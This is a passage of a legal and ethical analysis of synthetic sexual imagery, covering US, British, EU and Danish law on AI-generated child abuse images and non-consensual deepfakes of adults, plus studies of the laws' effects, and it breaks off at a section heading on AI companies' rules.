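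A lower-tech example may be the best support for the intuition. Suppose a man keeps a life-size doll with a female colleague's face in his bedroom, and no one else has ever seen it. If she found out, she would have good reason to object to what he had been doing all along, not only to the shock of finding out. Few people would say the same about a passing thought. It also makes no difference to her whether he carved the doll or printed it from her photographs. A sceptic can still say that the doll merely shows what he is like, as a fantasy might if she could read his mind, so the example makes a private wrong more plausible but doesn't prove it.

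The secret photograph is a much clearer case. Suppose the man who hid the camera in the flat never shows anyone the picture, and the woman never finds out. Almost everyone would say that he has wronged her, and Kirkpatrick can explain why, since she was entitled to decide who saw her undress. The stranger whose generated picture matches it pixel for pixel hasn't taken that decision from her.

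## Images of people who do not exist

The woman in the flat can object to the secret photograph because somebody filmed her, and to the lookalike because people may think it shows her. Nobody can make either objection to an image of a person who does not exist. Many people will conclude that such an image wrongs nobody if it shows an adult undressing, but very few will say the same if it shows the sexual abuse of a child. Yet nobody abused a child to make that picture, and viewers can't recognise anyone in it. Any case for banning it therefore has to rest on harm to people outside the picture, or on something other than harm.

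Lawyers now usually call pictures of this kind child sexual abuse material. "Fully synthetic" here means that software generated the image and that it shows no real child. Pictures that put a real child's face into a sexual scene differ because they have an identifiable victim.

### Why American law began with the child

The American rules start from the Supreme Court's *New York v. Ferber* (1982). New York had convicted a man for selling two films of boys to an undercover police officer. The state's highest court threw out the conviction because the statute also covered films that weren't obscene. Obscene works have no free-speech protection. A work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value.

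The Supreme Court reinstated the conviction and held that states may ban sexual films of real children whether or not they are obscene, mainly because of how the films are made. Such a film, even if blurred, is a permanent record of what someone did to the child, so its circulation adds to the harm, and the money from selling it encourages more abuse. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor stressed in a concurring opinion, summarised in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York v. Ferber*, that New York didn't have to exempt works of serious artistic value. That makes sense if the wrong lies in production, because artistic merit doesn't lessen the harm to the child. The Court also suggested that a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger.

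In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court let states extend the ban to photographs that people keep at home. It had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state can't punish someone merely for having obscene films in his own house, but it distinguished the two cases by the states' purposes. Ohio wanted to protect children by destroying the market for pictures of their abuse, whereas Georgia had wanted to protect viewers' minds from the films, which the Court thought a state had no right to do.

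### Congress tries appearance

In 1996 Congress widened the federal ban to cover any picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in a sexual scene. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the new wording, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The ban could have covered a serious film in which adults play teenage lovers. More importantly, nobody abuses a child to make a virtual image, so the reasons in *Ferber* and *Osborne* didn't apply.

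Congress replied with the PROTECT Act of 2003. One of its two approaches is a new definition of child pornography that includes computer images "indistinguishable" from pictures of a real minor. The definition covers images that an ordinary viewer would conclude show an actual child, but not drawings, cartoons, sculptures or paintings. Prosecutors can bring a case based on how a picture looks, but defendants have a complete defence if they can prove that nobody used a real child to make it.

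The other approach is a separate offence, section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which covers obscene pictures "of any kind" that show minors. It expressly includes cartoons, and prosecutors needn't show that the child exists.

This offence depends little on how an image was made or whether it looks like a photograph, as the case of Eddie Seaton shows. A jury convicted him of receiving obscene anime images, and he argued that the law couldn't apply to him because the images showed no real children. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction on the ground that obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional. His lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), arguing that the law shouldn't treat a rough cartoon like a realistic image because nobody could mistake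 it for a record of a real child.

Their petition also quotes the Senate's report on the PROTECT Act, which assumed that convincing, entirely virtual pictures would remain too expensive to make for the foreseeable future. On that assumption, almost any realistic picture was likely to show a real child, so it was reasonable to make the defendant prove otherwise. The assumption no longer holds, because image generators can make such pictures cheaply.

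### *United States v. Anderegg*

The leading case on generated images is now the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). According to the prosecutors, Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, generated obscene images of children on his laptop and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under section 1466A with producing and distributing the images, sending them to a child under 16 and possessing them. The prosecutors conceded that the images didn't show a real child and that they couldn't link the images to one. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and on 25 August 2026 all three appeal judges agreed with him.

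The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the laptop had crossed state lines and Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet. The judges replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines as well. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscene material about adults, but the judges thought that decision depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

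That left the question whether fully synthetic images are more like real abuse photographs, which *Osborne* lets states ban people from possessing even at home. The government argued that synthetic images could help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real material and hinder prosecutions. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. It had left room for the government to show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had only repeated its earlier arguments. The judges had misgivings about the result and said that only the Supreme Court could change it.

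The ruling is narrow. A man in Wisconsin can go to prison for making a picture that he then has a constitutional right to keep at home, and he may lose that right if he takes the picture elsewhere. *Synthetic Abuse Real Consequences* (2026), published by the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a Florida case from January 2026, *United States v. Yener*. The judge followed the reasoning of the trial court in *Anderegg* but let the charge stand because the police had found the images on a phone at a diner and in a storage unit. If an image's origin takes it outside *Osborne*, its protection depends on where its owner keeps it.

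Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion in *Anderegg*, added a concurrence that a second judge joined (reproduced in full in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg*, 2026). Lee asks the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case, because generated images are now "virtually indistinguishable" from photographs of real abuse. He notes that two justices foresaw this in 2002. One of them, Clarence Thomas, wrote that the government might one day have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images if it couldn't otherwise enforce the law against unlawful ones.

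Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the Supreme Court couldn't have imagined in 2002 that abuse images would be generated on this scale, and that its reasons should at least be reconsidered. The Court still hadn't settled the matter in November 2026, when Calvert (2026) called on it to clarify the law in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*.

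Even so, at least thirty states had changed their laws by July 2026 to cover generated material, according to NAAG. Alabama and Arkansas cover a generated picture only if it is virtually indistinguishable from one of a real minor. California covers pictures of what "appears to be" a person under 18, which is close to the wording the Supreme Court rejected in 2002. Courts have said little about these laws so far.

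### The British rule

Parliament took the other approach in 1994, long before software could turn a text description into a realistic image. The Protection of Children Act 1978 had banned indecent photographs of children in England and Wales. Parliament added "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer or in any other way. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the picture as showing a child. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists, and proving that the child doesn't exist is no defence. The picture need only be indecent, a much lower bar than obscenity, and possessing it at home is also a crime.

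Because the test is appearance, small details can decide the outcome. In a case from 2000, a man had taped together parts of two photographs. The court held that the result wasn't a pseudo-photograph, because it was obviously two photographs taped together. It added that a photocopy of it might well be one.

Parliament later extended the law to some pictures that don't look like photographs. Since 2008, the ban has included tracings and other images derived from an indecent photograph, so for these images it depends on how they were made. A 2009 law created a lesser offence of possessing pornographic cartoons and drawings of children if they are grossly offensive or obscene.

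| Picture kept at home | US federal law, following *Anderegg* | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of real abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Realistic image of no real child | Protected, though making or sharing it is a crime if it is obscene | Crime, on the same terms as a photograph |
| Cartoon drawn from imagination | Apparently the same as the realistic image | Lesser crime, if pornographic and grossly offensive or obscene |

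The two systems disagree most about the realistic image. American courts ask whether it harmed a child and find that it didn't, while the British rule applies whether or not a child was harmed. That makes the British rule far easier to apply, but it doesn't explain why someone should go to prison for a picture of a person who doesn't exist. The explanation has to come from the picture's effects or its sources.

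### Telling real victims from invented ones

When police find a photograph of abuse, they try to identify the child, who may still be in danger. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that realistic synthetic images slow this work, because investigators spend time looking for children who don't exist. Suppose a team can examine 100 real pictures a day, and ten of them lead to a child who needs help. If an equal number of synthetic pictures is added and nobody can tell them apart, the team will find five children a day instead of ten.

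The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects American reports of online abuse, received about 4,700 involving generative AI in 2023 and 400,000 in 2025, according to NAAG. The center could act on more than 182,000 of the 2025 reports. But reports involving AI can also concern people who typed a request, uploaded known abuse material or altered a real child's photograph. The totals therefore don't show how many fully synthetic images reached investigators or how many children waited longer for help. Ó Ciardha and colleagues rely mostly on reports by charities, police and journalists, which describe the problem but don't measure the delay.

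Software that recognises known abuse photographs doesn't help much here. It compares each file with a database of earlier ones, so it misses newly generated pictures. It also misses new photographs of real children, which investigators most need to find.

Prosecutors also worry that a defendant with photographs of real abuse will claim that a computer made them. The Supreme Court answered in 2002 that the government can't ban lawful speech just because it resembles unlawful speech. Justice Thomas was more sympathetic, but he observed that the government hadn't named anyone who had escaped conviction this way. A list of such acquittals would be the best evidence for the argument now, and the government didn't offer one in *Anderegg*.

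The PROTECT Act's defence deals with part of the problem by making the defendant prove that no real child was involved. That is hard for a defendant who didn't make the image and doesn't know how it was made, as the Court warned in 2002. A bill that would abolish the defence was still in committee in Congress in July 2026, according to NAAG.

The argument also supports a ban on sharing synthetic images better than a ban on possessing them. The images slow investigators down mainly when they circulate, and sharing obscene ones is already a federal crime. An image that stays on someone's laptop takes up investigators' time only if the police search the laptop. They may then find thousands of files and have to work out whether any of the children are real, so a ban on possession would still help investigators, but less than the reporting figures suggest.

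Appearance is essential to all of this, since nobody mistakes a cartoon for a child in danger, but it matters only because people cannot tell from a realistic picture how it was made. If every generator left a mark that nobody could remove or forge, the problem would largely disappear even though the pictures looked the same. No such mark exists, and a forged one would be dangerous. Lee's concurrence cites a warning that abusers may make photographs of real children look computer-generated so that nobody searches for the victims.

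### Grooming

Some abusers show children sexual pictures to persuade them that the acts shown are normal. American courts have heard many such cases, and Congress found in 1996 that the risk was the same whether the pictures showed real or computer-generated children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite reports that offenders now use synthetic images for grooming.

They also report that in 11% of financial sexual extortion reports where the offender's tactics were identifiable, the offender threatened the child with fabricated sexual pictures of that child. This is a serious harm, but because the pictures showed the threatened children, it is not evidence about pictures of children who don't exist.

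In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the government can't ban something for adults merely because someone might show it to a child. The Court didn't deny that virtual images could help an abuser, but it noted that cartoons, video games and sweets can too. States can punish a person who shows a child such an image, and Anderegg still faces the charge of sending images to a minor.

The Seventh Circuit thought realistic images might prove more dangerous than cartoons. This is plausible, because a child who is shown a realistic image by an abuser may take it for a photograph and believe that another child really did these things. Nobody seems to have tested this, and an experiment would be unethical. Even if it is true, the harm doesn't strictly depend on realism, since a cartoon may also influence a young child. It depends even less on how the picture was made, because it makes no difference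 to the child whether a camera or a generator produced it.

### Demand and attitudes

People disagree about whether synthetic images would increase or reduce the abuse of real children. Viewing them might lead someone to want real material or to think of abuse as acceptable. Viewers might instead use them in place of real material, in which case a ban could make things worse.

In 2002, the Supreme Court leaned towards the view that virtual images would replace real ones. It reasoned that if buyers found virtual images as good as real ones, few producers would risk prison by abusing children. This assumes that abuse photographs are made for sale, and many may not be. The Senate report on the PROTECT Act describes them as a by-product of abuse, not the main reason for it. A man who abuses a child and photographs the abuse won't stop because other people can generate pictures. But the same point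 weakens the argument in *Osborne* that punishing buyers protects children by shrinking the market, at least where nobody is selling anything.

Nearly all research on people who use abuse material concerns real photographs. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Insoll and others, in which users who looked at such material more often, or at more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. Many also feared that what they watched would lead them to do worse. The study can't show whether the viewing or the inclination to abuse came first, since the people most inclined to abuse children may also look at the most pictures.

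Other studies compare whole populations, and some found that sexual offences fell as pornography, including abuse material, became easier to get. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that these were natural experiments, in which many other things changed at the same time.

The judges in *Anderegg* reviewed the literature themselves and called the results inconclusive. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of people sentenced for possession had also engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence. But that figure covers only people the police caught, and it doesn't show that the pictures caused the conduct. In 2012, the Commission reported that most research had not found that viewing abuse material causes people with no other risk factors to commit sexual offences.

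In 2018, before the current generators existed, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri defended tolerating synthetic images, arguing that material made without children might not be harmful in itself and might keep some people from offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that using such material is not comparable to supervised drug treatment, because nobody controls the dose. Users can request increasingly extreme pictures in private, and online groups may encourage them to go further. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse material, found some users discussing synthetic images as a "gateway" to the real thing.

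These are reasons for concern, but they don't show how most users behave. Ó Ciardha and colleagues accept that some carefully controlled material, unlike what people now generate, might help certain people avoid offending. But they say that anyone who calls synthetic abuse images harmless needs extraordinary evidence. American courts instead require the government to justify restricting speech. Because the evidence is so thin, much of the disagreement is about which side should have to prove its case.

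An argument similar to Öhman's about deepfake pornography applies here. Even if the picture shows no particular child, a habit of looking at children this way may threaten children as a group. That would explain why many people find these pictures so much worse than violent ones. But this is still a claim about the habit's effects, so it needs the same evidence, which is missing.

The argument about attitudes does not depend mainly on how a picture was made or whether it looks like a photograph. If such pictures change how people think about children, a drawing or a written story might do so too. Realism matters more to the argument about substitution, where it counts in favour of the pictures because only a convincing image could replace a photograph.

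### Abuse images in the training data

A generated image of a person who does not exist may still derive partly from images of real victims, through the model's training data. In 2023 the researcher David Thiel found links to abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned pictures. Its makers later issued a cleaned version, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that the training data for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion included at least some illegal material. Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, and Lee's concurrence cites a finding that a major training collection held hundreds of abuse images.

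This seems to bring the case back to *Ferber*. If the generator learned from a record of a child's abuse, somebody has used that record again, and the survivor may reasonably object. But hundreds of pictures in five billion is fewer than one in five million. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, removing even the 500 most influential of about 100,000 photographs changed a generated image only modestly. A few hundred abuse photographs could matter much more to an image of abuse than to one of a bicycle, though nobody has shown how much. The link to real victims is far stronger when someone deliberately adapts a model using their pictures.

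It also isn't clear that the survivor's complaint is about each new picture. Suppose a man learns to draw by studying photographs that someone took of a woman through her bedroom window. His later drawings of invented people don't show her. She can still object to what he did with the photographs, and demand that he destroy them, without having a claim over every drawing he makes. Similarly, a survivor's strongest complaint is against whoever put photographs of the survivor into the training data and whoever keeps using the model after finding out.

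Texas has a law that fits this complaint. According to NAAG, it is a separate felony there to use a child's image with intent to train a model to produce abuse material. That use is an offence whatever the model later generates.

Lee also raises the possibility that people who want better generators will seek out more photographs of real abuse to train them. The argument about markets in *Osborne* would then apply again. The government didn't make this argument, however, and Lee says the record in the case contained too little evidence to assess it.

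The argument from training data is the only one here that depends mainly on how the images were made, so unlike the others, it can't justify banning pictures from a model that learned from no abuse material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that removing such material from the training data may not be enough to stop a model from producing abuse images. A ban based only on training data would therefore allow some abuse images and forbid others that look the same.

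### Which pictures each argument covers

Obscenity belongs in the comparison because it is the ground on which American prosecutors now rely.

| Argument for a ban | Must the picture look like a photograph? | Does its origin matter? | Would it cover a cartoon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misleads investigators | Yes | Yes, because they can't tell what it is | No |
| Abusers can use it for grooming | No, though realism may help them | No | Yes |
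| It sustains the market for real material | Perhaps | No | Doubtful |
| It changes how users think or behave | Unknown | No | Perhaps |
| The model learned from real abuse | No | Yes | Yes, if the same model made it |
| It is obscene | No | No | Yes |

A ban is hardest to justify on these grounds when a man makes a picture using a model with clean training data and keeps it private. The picture doesn't reuse any survivor's photograph, no child sees it, and it adds to an investigator's work only if the police search his computer. The main remaining worry is its effect on him, and research hasn't yet established whether that worry is justified. Britain bans such pictures. A legislator who supports that ban has to argue either that an uncertain risk to children is reason enough, or that some pictures are so vile that the law may forbid them even if they harm nobody.

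## How laws on images of real people draw the line

Britain can punish someone for keeping a realistic sexual picture of a child who doesn't exist. For sexual pictures of adults, lawmakers have mostly acted only when a real person is identifiable. Their laws differ on whether the picture must also look like a photograph, how it must have been made, and whether it must have caused harm.

The main statute in the United States is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, *Public Law 119–12* (2025). It covers real intimate photographs and "digital forgeries", which are intimate pictures of an identifiable person made with software or other "technological means", including by altering a real photograph. To count as a digital forgery, a picture must also be indistinguishable from an authentic picture of the person depicted when a reasonable person views it as a whole.

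Publishing a forgery of an adult online is a crime if she didn't consent and the publisher either meant to harm her or did harm her. Psychological harm is enough. The offence doesn't apply if the picture shows a matter of public concern, or something she voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum sentence is two years.

### Cartoons, flaws and labels

A pupil who sends the whole school a nude cartoon of a teacher doesn't commit this offence, however recognisable the teacher is, because the word "indistinguishable" excludes cartoons.

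Flawed pictures are harder to classify. The phrase "as a whole" probably helps a prosecutor if the generator has drawn a sixth finger that few viewers would notice. It may help the defendant if the picture shows a real woman undressing on the moon, because a reasonable person knows that no camera recorded the scene, even if her body looks photographic. The result could also depend on how closely a reasonable person looks, since viewers' success at spotting fakes varies widely between tests.

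The Act doesn't mention labels, so it is unclear whether a caption counts as part of the picture. Suppose a man publishes a realistic picture of the woman in the flat with "AI-generated" printed across the bottom. He may have a defence if the caption counts, because a reasonable person can then tell the picture from an authentic one, but he has none if only the scene counts.

The *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would let victims sue, would count a picture as a forgery even if a label, accompanying information or the setting implies that it is fake. Congress would also declare in the bill's findings that the harms "are not mitigated through labels". This claim is too strong, because a label could save a woman's job if her employer trusted it. But it fits the evidence that people mock, blame and harass women over pictures they know are fake.

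The finding seems inconsistent with the rest of the bill, which keeps the "indistinguishable" test. Viewers can tell from either a label or a cartoon style that the scene never happened, but under the bill a cartoon style defeats the woman's claim and a label has no effect on it. So the drafters can't have thought that deception was the only harm. They may have believed that photographic detail degrades her even when nobody is fooled, or they may have wanted to leave satirists alone.

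The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026. It was still stalled in the House on 17 November, according to CBS News's *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). If the bill becomes law, a defendant under the TAKE IT DOWN Act could argue that Congress knows how to rule out labels as a defense and chose not to in 2025.

The two texts also differ over a picture of an invented woman with a real woman's name under it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires the picture to show the real woman's face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, so a name alone probably isn't enough. Under the bill, accompanying information can identify her, but her body must also appear in the picture. It is unclear whether an invented body with her name attached would qualify.

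### Different rules for photographs and forgeries

The secret photograph and the chance lookalike match pixel for pixel. American laws on pictures of adults still treat real and forged pictures differently, so they depend on more than appearance.

| | Real photograph | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition for the crime of publishing it | She had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained it, and the publisher knew or should have known | She didn't consent to publication |
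| Maximum sentence for publishing it | 2 years | 2 years |
| Maximum sentence for threatening to publish it | 2 years | 18 months |
| What she could sue over under the DEFIANCE bill | Disclosing it | Disclosing it, making it, possessing it with intent to disclose it, or soliciting and receiving it |

A photograph records a real occasion, so a court can ask whether the person shown expected privacy at the time. A forged scene has no such occasion, so the drafters made consent the test instead. This reasoning is close to Koplin and Bhatia's view that an invented body can't reveal anything private about the real one. The drafters of the DEFIANCE bill seem less sure, because they wrote in its findings that victims' privacy is violated.

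The equal maximum sentences for publishing real and fake images fit the view that harm depends on how an image looks, but the lower maximum for threatening to publish a fake is harder to justify. A threat may have less power over a woman who can truthfully say that the picture is fake, but she can say the same after publication, when the maximum sentences are equal.

The DEFIANCE bill is tougher on forgeries than on real photographs, and the way forgeries are made is a good reason for this. Making a forgery without asking may itself wrong the person depicted, whereas a couple may happily take an intimate photograph together and the wrong comes later, when one of them shares it. Even so, the bill doesn't fully adopt Kirkpatrick's idea of a wrong without harm. To sue over production alone, the person depicted must show that the maker knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making the picture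 harmed them or was reasonably likely to. Öhman's deepfake, which nobody else can ever discover, would fail that test. A similar file on an ordinary phone might pass it, because it could leak.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's exception for things the person depicted voluntarily exposed makes sense for photographs but fits forgeries badly. In Kirkpatrick's copied scene, the actor really performed the act and released it commercially, so publishing the copy seems to fall outside the Act even if he never agreed to the copy. The exception suits a law that protects secrets, but the actor objects that somebody else decided to put his face in a new performance.

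### Removing a picture within 48 hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act also gives victims a faster remedy than a trial. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove an intimate picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, but the victim has to make another request if someone generates a slightly different picture.

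It is unclear whether this duty covers fakes. In *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the Congressional Research Service points out that the criminal provisions mention both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions". A court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the duty covers forgeries too.

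The broader reading is better. If platforms had to remove only real photographs, a woman would have to claim that a fake was real to get it removed, and the platform would have two days to investigate how it was made. The broader reading might also reach further than the criminal offence. The removal provisions don't repeat the "indistinguishable" test, so she could argue that they cover even the recognisable cartoon.

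Platforms have little reason to investigate. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the Act protects a platform that removes an apparently unlawful picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. That helps victims, but also makes it easy to get a lawful picture removed by complaining about it.

### Two European rules

The European Union's AI Act contains one rule about misleading viewers and another about sexual pictures. Under its definition, a deep fake is content that someone made or altered with AI, that resembles real people, places, events, organisations or things, and that a viewer would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful" (as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, those who use AI systems to make deep fakes have had to disclose that the content is artificial.

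This definition is much wider than the American one. It would cover a convincing fake of a real town under water, even with no people in the image. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, chatbots, AI-generated text* notes that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the duty to label applies even when the maker doesn't intend to deceive. The final guidelines extend to "plausibly existing subjects" and put more weight on context, according to European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). A realistic portrait of an invented woman may therefore need a label, even though she resembles nobody in particular.

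Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations* explains that small technical edits, such as reducing noise or correcting colours, don't normally turn a photograph into a deep fake. For clearly artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

All this makes sense if the harm is to viewers, but it does little to protect the woman in the picture. A company could publish a sexual deepfake of her and still comply with this rule by labeling it clearly.

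The other rule, added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans "nudification" systems and has applied since 2 December 2026. It prohibits supplying or using an AI system to generate or manipulate realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent to the generation or manipulation itself. Suppliers break the rule if the system is meant for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and they haven't taken reasonable precautions. Users break it only if they set out to make such material.

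The European Union's ban applies even if nobody publishes the picture, mistakes it for a photograph or proves that it caused harm. In the regulation's preamble, the EU describes such material as sexual violence and abuse, and lists dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life among the interests at stake. It also says that these systems "enable abuse at scale", which helps explain why the ban targets the tools.

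The ban still depends on appearance, but it uses a different test from the American one. According to the preamble, a picture is realistic if it shows a person's face or body credibly, even if the setting is unrealistic or the body doesn't quite match theirs. The picture of the woman on the moon therefore counts as realistic. The preamble excludes "cartoonish or physically impossible" bodies, so if a generator gave her three arms, the picture might fall outside the ban.

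According to the preamble, the ban interferes with freedom of expression, and limiting it to realistic pictures of identifiable people keeps that interference proportionate. Lawmakers thought that banning nude cartoons of a teacher, for example, would threaten too much legitimate speech, which doesn't imply that such cartoons are harmless. AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) had also supported the ban but asked lawmakers to exclude images of people who don't exist.

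The list of intimate parts creates a larger gap. The ban doesn't cover a realistic picture of a partly undressed woman if it shows no intimate part and no sexually explicit activity, so many of the bikini pictures that users requested from Grok fall outside it. The preamble gives clothes try-on apps as an example of what lawmakers wanted to leave alone. But a try-on app and a man humiliating a colleague can produce the same picture. A rule based on visible skin can't separate these cases, though a rule based on consent could.

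The AI Act places the duties of a user on "deployers", and its definition of that term also excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The man who uses an app at home to make a picture of his colleague is therefore left to national criminal law, but the Act still applies to the company that supplies the app.

### Britain and Denmark

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create or request a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, even in private. Both offences have been in force since February 2026. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state, but it can't be only a real photograph or film. The prosecution has to prove that the person didn't consent and that the defendant didn't reasonably believe they had. It doesn't have to prove that the defendant shared the image,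 wanted to hurt anyone or had a sexual motive, though the defendant can argue that he had a reasonable excuse.

Of these laws, this one is closest to Kirkpatrick's position. A man who makes a deepfake of a woman commits the offence even if he never shows it to anyone. Asking someone else to make one is also an offence, which suggests that Parliament objected to what he set out to do to her as well as to the result. The offence doesn't depend on the tool, so a painter whose picture of an actress could pass for a photograph seems to be in the same position as a man who uses an app.

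In July 2025, Denmark's government published a draft amendment to the country's copyright law that would give everyone the right to stop others from publishing realistic digital imitations of their face, body, voice or other personal characteristics without their consent. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death, and satire and parody would be exempt.

The Danish draft covers more than sexual images. It would apply to Räsänen's imagined deepfake of Giorgia Meloni eating an apple, unless that counted as satire. The draft is therefore closer to de Ruiter's right to digital self-representation than to the laws on intimate images. It treats a person's likeness as theirs to license, which is an argument about authority. But it applies only once someone makes the imitation public, so it wouldn't cover Öhman's secret deepfake. Copyright law is also an odd place for such a right,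 since a face isn't a work that anybody created.

### The test images under each law

The table assumes that each picture shows enough of the woman's body to count as intimate, that she hasn't consented, and that the person responsible publishes it and harms her. For the European rules, it also assumes that a business made the picture. The entries are interpretations of the legal wording, and courts may disagree with some of them.

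| Test image | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU label | EU ban | British offence of making | Danish draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret photograph | Yes, as a real photograph | No | No | No, but other offences apply | No |
| Edited photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image made from a famous woman's name alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chance lookalike | Doubtful | Apparently yes | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
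| Photorealistic painting by hand | Probably not | No | No | Apparently yes | No |
| Recognisable cartoon made from a photograph | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unrecognisable image made from someone's photograph | No | Perhaps | No | No | No |
| Image of no one | No | Perhaps | No | No | No |

None of these laws requires proof that a woman's photographs were used to make the image. They treat an image generated from a famous woman's name the same as an edited photograph of her, despite its weaker causal link to her. This avoids the need for difficult evidence about what a model learned. But a woman who is unrecognisable in an image made from her photograph has no claim under any of the laws on intimate images, though on Benn's view she might have a weak one.

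The tool used to make an image is the main aspect of its origin that matters under these laws. The American, European and Danish texts all refer to software, AI or digital techniques, so they mostly don't cover the painting. The laws probably focus on these tools because far more people can use an app than can paint that well.

Whether a law covers an image that resembles a real woman by chance depends on the law's purpose. A rule against misleading viewers can cover it, because viewers will be misled whatever its maker intended. Criminal laws usually require a guilty state of mind, and a man who has never heard of the woman can hardly know that he is publishing a picture of her without her consent. The preamble to the European ban expressly excludes accidental generation. If a neighbour finds the picture and posts it under her name, an American prosecutor would have a much stronger case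 against the neighbour, who knows whom viewers will see in it. He might still argue that the picture isn't "of" her, and a court would then have to decide a question about depiction that philosophers haven't settled.

The cartoon is the only recognisable picture that every law in the table leaves out. If recognisability causes most of the harm to the person shown, as the evidence about labelled pictures suggests, then these laws draw the line in the wrong place for the teacher. Lawmakers can argue that protecting caricature justifies leaving cartoons out. A narrower exception for satire would also protect most caricature, but courts would have to decide which nude cartoons are satire.

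### Effects so far

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these laws reduces the number of pictures. The best study so far, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, covers the first months of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The House passed the Act on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such pictures, closed after a service provider dropped it. The researchers treated the two events as one shock and tracked posts on 4chan and two unnamed sites from November 2024 through September 2025.

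The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the shock. For each section where users posted or requested deepfakes, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a weighted average that had followed a similar path before the shock. They measured how far the deepfake section differed from that average afterwards.

| Section | Average weekly difference from the estimate |
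|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts |
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more posts |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | 103 more posts |
| Site B, "Fakes" | 17 more posts (no clear change) |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | 65 fewer posts (no clear change) |

To check whether such gaps could arise by chance, the researchers repeated the analysis as if each comparison section had received the shock. On site A, the deepfake section stood out most of 27 sections, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or about 0.04. The 4chan section also ranked first, but of only ten sections, so its p-value could not fall below 0.1. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86% asked for a sexual fake of someone, and most seemed to be about private people, such as wives, classmates and colleagues.

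The study is good evidence that deepfake activity on these sites didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that the law and the closure caused the increase. Activity on site A began to diverge from its estimate in March, before the House voted, and 4chan was offline for much of the second half of April. Image generators were also improving throughout 2025, which would raise the number of AI pictures relative to other pornography regardless of what Congress did. Site B's "AI-generated" tag covers any picture made with AI, whether or not it shows a real person, so some of the growth there may have been in pictures of invented people.

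The data also end more than seven months before platforms had to start removing pictures on request. The study therefore tests whether the prospect of prosecution deterred people on sites that tolerated deepfakes, which it apparently didn't. The study can't show whether a woman can now get a picture removed from a mainstream platform within two days, which may matter more to her than the total number of posts on 4chan.

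It is too early to judge the European ban. The day after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

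## How AI companies and models draw the line, and how they should

Criminal law usually applies after a man has made or published a picture. The company whose software he uses can stop him earlier by refusing his request, without having to prove anything to a jury. But it has to decide within seconds, based on a sentence and perhaps a photograph, and it normally knows nothing about the woman he wants to depict.

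### What the written rules forbid

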